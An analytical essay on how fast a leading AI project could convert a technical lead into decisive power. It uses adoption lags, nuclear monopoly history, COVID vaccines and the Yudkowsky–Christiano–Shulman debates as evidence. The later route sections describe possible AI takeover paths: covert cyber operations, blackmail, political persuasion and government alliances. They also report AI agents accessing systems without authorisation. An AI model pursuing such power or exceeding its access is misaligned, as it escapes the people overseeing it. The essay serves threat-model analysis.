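The historical record mostly measures output across a whole economy, which a single early user barely affects. If 1% of factories raise their output by 25%, total output rises by 0.25%, an increase that normal yearly variation can easily hide. America's largest nut and bolt factory, in North Tonawanda, New York, had arranged its machines around electric group drive by 1897, more than twenty years before national productivity accelerated. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure steam engines decades before they made economic sense for textile mills.

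So the first users of a technology can benefit long before the average firm does. The benefit in these cases was moderate. An extra 20 or 30% of output made a factory more competitive, but it didn't let the owner overpower the rest of the industry, let alone a government.

Output is also a poor measure of power. The atomic bomb changed relations between states in 1945 without raising productivity, so statistics on output per hour would not have shown the change. A long adoption lag in the economy therefore doesn't settle whether one AI project could turn its lead into power sooner.

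## Whether adoption lags would bind a leading AI project

Factory owners took decades to replace their line shafts with electric motors, but that delay matters less to an AI project that doesn't need outside customers to adopt its models. Its staff could start using a new model the day it was ready, without a public release. OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents within months.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected the most advanced AI to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. If so, a long adoption lag would help the leading project, because it would be using the new system while everyone else was still working with older ones.

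### Ways around the lag

Software also spreads faster than machinery. Copying a model takes only a computer with room for it, while each new electric factory needed its own motors. If 300,000 copies (in line with Eth and Davidson's estimate) ran around the clock at human speed, they would work as many hours as 1.3 million full-time employees, fewer than Walmart has. If each copy also thought 30 times as fast, as Forethought assumes for automated researchers, they would match 38 million full-time employees, more than Britain's workforce. But they could do only work that people can do on a computer.

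In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman gave a further reason to expect shorter lags. Most earlier machines did only part of a job and needed people to do the rest and to work out how to introduce them. He expected later AI to handle more of its own deployment and depend less on human workers, so its economic effect would accelerate. He went through the American economy industry by industry and found plenty of room for this. Robotic factories are already legal, and warehouses and software development face few rules. Where the law requires a licensed doctor or lawyer, that person could pass on the AI's advice and serve many more people. AI could also coach manual workers through tasks they had never learned.

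Coaching of this kind would have removed one of the main delays in electrification. A factory owner in 1905 had to find someone who knew how to lay out a floor without line shafts. A capable AI could have given every owner that expertise at once.

Yudkowsky found Shulman's picture too optimistic. He pointed to things that firms could already do but didn't, such as running robotic cars in cities fitted with fences and electronic gates. He also argued that Amazon couldn't ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouses became ten times cheaper to run. He blamed much of the lag on regulation and slow bureaucracies, and expected governments that forbid people to build houses to forbid AI to build them too. Shulman answered that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of foolishness, and that AI would still be very powerful even if its effects were reduced by a similar amount.

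Christiano expected powerful AI to be fast to deploy, current AI to be slow, and systems in between to take an intermediate time. A project with a sudden gain might well have an intermediate system. In August 2026, people still took part in all the research that Anthropic's index covers, though few organisations are keener than Anthropic to automate their work. A system a year ahead of the AI in use then would probably need a lot of human help outside a laboratory.

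### What still takes time

AI can shorten the part of a lag spent thinking. A ten-year lag might be half research, planning and training, and half building, waiting for results and getting permission. If AI made the first half 100 times faster, the lag would still be just over five years.

Construction is slow even when rushed. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, which was exceptionally quick for a data centre, and it started with an empty factory building. An experiment on a growing cell or a corroding metal takes as long as the process itself. A simulation can sometimes replace the experiment, but only where researchers already have enough data to trust the simulation.

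The project would also need other people to consent, or at least not to notice. A gigawatt data centre has a known address, buys power from a utility, and employs electricians and guards who can refuse to work. A government that felt threatened could cut off the data centre's electricity the same day.

Rivals can copy a method within months. They can also pool their machines, press suppliers to stop deliveries or ask governments to step in, and they would have more reason to do so as the leading project came closer to dominating them. Secrecy delays these reactions, but the project must eventually give it up to gain power, because people would notice it building weapons factories or taking over industries.

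### Whether GDP would show it

Christiano measured takeoff speed by world output, the sum of all countries' GDP, and thought output would probably double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so governments and rivals would have years of warning.

Yudkowsky expected no such warning. His main forecast was economic growth of about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, which would leave the AI, not its developer, in control. He argued that world output tends to stay on trend, but that an AI able to build its own microscopic machinery could leave that trend with nothing to pull it back.

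One can doubt GDP as a measure without accepting that forecast. European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output sped up mainly in the nineteenth century. This is good evidence that power can shift before output does. Some conquests were also quick. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in about two years, though he had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of his opponents. But Europeans took about two centuries to dominate the oceans, so this history is poor evidence that power can shift within weeks.

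Cost could also keep a powerful AI out of the statistics. If the first copies cost $10,000 an hour to run, they would replace hardly any workers, and output would barely change. But for about $67 million, a rich firm could run ten of them around the clock for four weeks and use them to plan a political campaign or design a weapon. A government might also keep its best systems to itself.

Shulman agreed that human-level AI would probably lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. But he expected weaker systems to produce a lot of economic value beforehand, by making up for their limits with advantages such as huge amounts of experience. This seems especially likely for an improvement that needs future hardware, because revenue from earlier models helps pay for that hardware.

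Growth figures can't easily settle the dispute. Shah observed that the two sides agree on almost everything that happens before the sudden jump Yudkowsky expects, so no bet between them would pay out before then. Ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence against a sudden shift in power. Rapid growth wouldn't prove that a shift was under way either, since a technology that all countries adopt together can raise output without changing which country is strongest.

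### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best historical candidate for a sudden technological jump with military consequences. In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT by weight. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times TNT and the best of 1960 at 5 million times. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the jump to the 1945 bomb equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

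Early atomic bombs were expensive for their power. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, the explosive energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself and $16,800 from an early atomic bomb, or $111,000 including the Manhattan Project. For a much later American plan, the same energy would cost about $400. These estimates are rough. The $16,800 figure comes from a story in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

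Cost per ton also leaves out the advantage of destroying a city with one aircraft instead of hundreds. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, compares the cost per person killed. By that measure, atomic bombs were about as expensive as firebombing during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950.

Shulman thought the big gains in military power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb and over the next decade. The official stockpile figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) fit his timing. The last column is total power divided by the number of weapons.

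| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total power, in megatons of TNT | Average power, in kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 | 80 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 62 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,190 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,100 |

Total explosive yield rose about 100-fold between 1945 and 1949 and almost 700-fold in the next six years. Megatons exaggerate the later increase, because the area a blast destroys grows only as about the two-thirds power of its yield. Corrected for this, the increase is still about 100-fold from 1945 to 1949, and from 1949 it is at most 190-fold by 1955 and at most 1,400-fold by 1960. The figures support Shulman on when the increase happened, but they don't account for cost, so they can't confirm how much yield each dollar bought.

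The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take 400 bombs. When President Truman learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was, he "looked grim and gray". The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the bombs they had. The stockpile passed 400 in 1951, two years after the first Soviet test. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher early figures, including 235 bombs in 1949, but its count also first passes 400 in 1951.

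In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what the planned attack would achieve, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assumed that every bomb would be delivered, in attacks on 70 target areas over about 30 days. They estimated up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but concluded that the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe. They saw great advantages in using the bomb early, but thought that other forces would have to act promptly to exploit them fully.

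Those other forces were the bomb's complementary investment. The air force needed bombers, crews, bases and maps as well as warheads. A later war plan listed 123 target areas, and the air force first had to send reconnaissance flights over more than half of them. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) counts nearly 5,000 bombers bought since 1945 mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Norris adds that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, so the United States could neither keep nor use its superiority.

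The hydrogen bomb followed the same pattern. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* dates the presidential decision on the bomb to 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. The large increase in US megatonnage came in 1955, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device.

People still disagree about whether the American nuclear monopoly was decisive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that a four-year lead would be enough and a two-year lead would not. The gap between the first American and Soviet tests was four years and six weeks. Some readers of the post thought that the United States could have stopped the Soviet bomb programme but was unwilling to kill millions of people. Others replied that the United States had too few bombs, that fighters could shoot down its slow aircraft, and that it didn't know where the Soviet sites were.

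Harmon and colleagues give the second group some support, but they considered a war that the Soviet Union had started, not an American threat to stop its bomb programme. A determined government might have got more from the monopoly than the United States did, but nothing in the record suggests that it could have done so within weeks.

One reader thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison for AI, because software is trivial to mass-produce once written. This is a real difference. Truman had 13 bombs when he needed 400, but a project with one working model wouldn't face that shortage as long as it had enough chips to run the copies. It would still need the equivalent of the bombers, bases and reconnaissance flights.

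### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of how far urgency can shorten a lag. Yudkowsky used vaccines to argue that better technology often makes no difference. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time." If he was right, an AI that could get around the bureaucracy would remove almost the whole delay.

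Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, the large trial started on 27 July, and the American regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. A perfect design AI would have saved two of those days. The quick design also depended on years of earlier research into related viruses.

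Bureaucracy took up less of the remaining time than Yudkowsky suggested. The regulator spent 18 days on Moderna's application. In the large trial, about 30,000 people received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Choosing to infect volunteers deliberately might have saved months, but they would still have needed weeks after injection to build up immunity.

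Yudkowsky also complained that Shulman's kind of reasoning would have predicted, in early 2020, that some country would allow vaccines long before American approval. This did happen to some extent when Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the large trial. But that was seven months after the virus's genome was published, and Russia began mass vaccination only in December. So even a government that didn't wait for the large trial needed most of a year, partly because it had to manufacture the doses.

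Manufacturing also delayed other vaccines. Pfizer cut its 2020 supply target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because of problems with raw materials. In early 2022, about two years after the vaccines were designed, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

This was still much faster than the previous record for a new vaccine, about four years for mumps in the 1960s. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies prepared factories during the trials. Shulman had correctly bet that high demand would make approval and deployment faster than ever before, though he lost a bet at even odds that the United States would control the pandemic. Money and urgency cut the lag by about three-quarters in a heavily regulated industry, but most of the world's governments wanted the vaccines to succeed, and a project trying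 to overpower those governments could not expect such help.

### Routes to a decisive advantage

The time a project needs depends on how it tries to turn its lead into power. The times in this table are rough judgements, based partly on historical cases.

| Route | What the project needs besides the AI | Shortest plausible time |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | factories, energy, materials and customers | several years |
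| New weapons | tests, production lines, delivery systems and trained crews | one to two years |
| Cyber operations | access to targets, and a way to keep control after they respond | days to do damage, months or more to gain lasting control |
| Political influence | an organisation, trusted people and legal or armed authority | weeks with strong support already in place, otherwise years |
| Research lead | compute, experiments and one of the other routes | weeks to months, for the research alone |

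**Economic growth.** A firm producing $100 billion of goods and services a year accounts for less than 0.1% of world output (roughly $120 trillion). Even if the rest of the world stopped growing, the firm would have to double in size a little more than ten times to match everybody else combined. This would take about ten years at one doubling a year. It would take about ten weeks at one doubling a week, the fastest rate in Hanson's projection for a future economy, but in that projection everybody else is growing rapidly too. To do it in four weeks, the firm would have to double every 2.7 days, far faster than any industry that depends on buildings and power stations has ever grown.

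**Weapons and military use.** War can greatly shorten development. In 1940 North American Aviation finished the first prototype of its Mustang fighter in 102 days, but the aircraft did not reach combat until 1942 or escort bombers deep into Germany until the winter of 1943–44. Better software for weapons that an army already owns could spread much faster, perhaps in weeks, because it requires no manufacturing. The project would still need the army's cooperation, and soldiers have good reason to test such software first because their lives would depend on it.

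A project trying to prevail over everyone would also have to stop nuclear-armed states from retaliating. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists six requirements for doing so, and argues that deterrence has survived because meeting them at the necessary scale costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. Much depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each additional weapon the other side fields. If stopping a missile costs three times as much as building one, a defender with twice the attacker's budget still can't keep up. AI could improve that ratio by designing cheaper interceptors or finding hidden submarines. The defender would then have to manufacture and install the equipment in large numbers, while its opponents watched and decided how to respond.

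Cyber operations need the least new equipment of these routes and could be the fastest. AI agents already accessed external computer systems without authorisation in 2026. But doing damage is much easier than gaining power. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world within hours and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, which took about ten days. Russia gained no control over Maersk or any of the countries affected.

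A sufficiently capable AI might do better by staying hidden, or by attacking so many systems at once that nobody could repair them in time. One reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* objected that AI must still move atoms for anything really bad to happen, and another replied that it could do many bad things just by moving electrons. Theft, sabotage and blackmail can be done that way. But to keep ruling people who know what has happened, the project would need some power over them that would last even if they disconnected or replaced their machines or bombed its data centre.

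**Political influence.** Persuasion doesn't require building factories, and a few people in the right offices can command armies that already exist. Yudkowsky sketched a milder scenario, offered as science fiction, in which a group uses advanced language models on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. In his scenario, this doubles world output over four years.

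Political power can change hands within weeks. Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament gave his government the power to make laws without it. But his party had spent more than a decade building an organisation, a paramilitary force and a large following. An AI could write speeches and plan a campaign immediately, but gaining loyalty and legal authority would probably take longer. Germany in 1933 was also far from able to overpower the rest of the world.

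A project could extend its research lead within weeks, since it needs nobody's permission to run experiments on its own machines. In the middle of Forethought's range, four weeks of automated research would produce about 16 weeks of ordinary progress. The better software and plans would give the project power over others only if it used them through markets, weapons, computer networks or politics. A large research lead could speed up each of these routes to power, most where the remaining work is software and persuasion, and least where it is building things.

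The routes can also be combined. The quickest combination is probably an alliance between the project and a powerful government, which already has the army, intelligence services, legal authority and electricity supply that the project lacks. The project would then avoid much of the complementary investment, but the government might end up with the advantage, as when Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb and the American government decided what to do with it.
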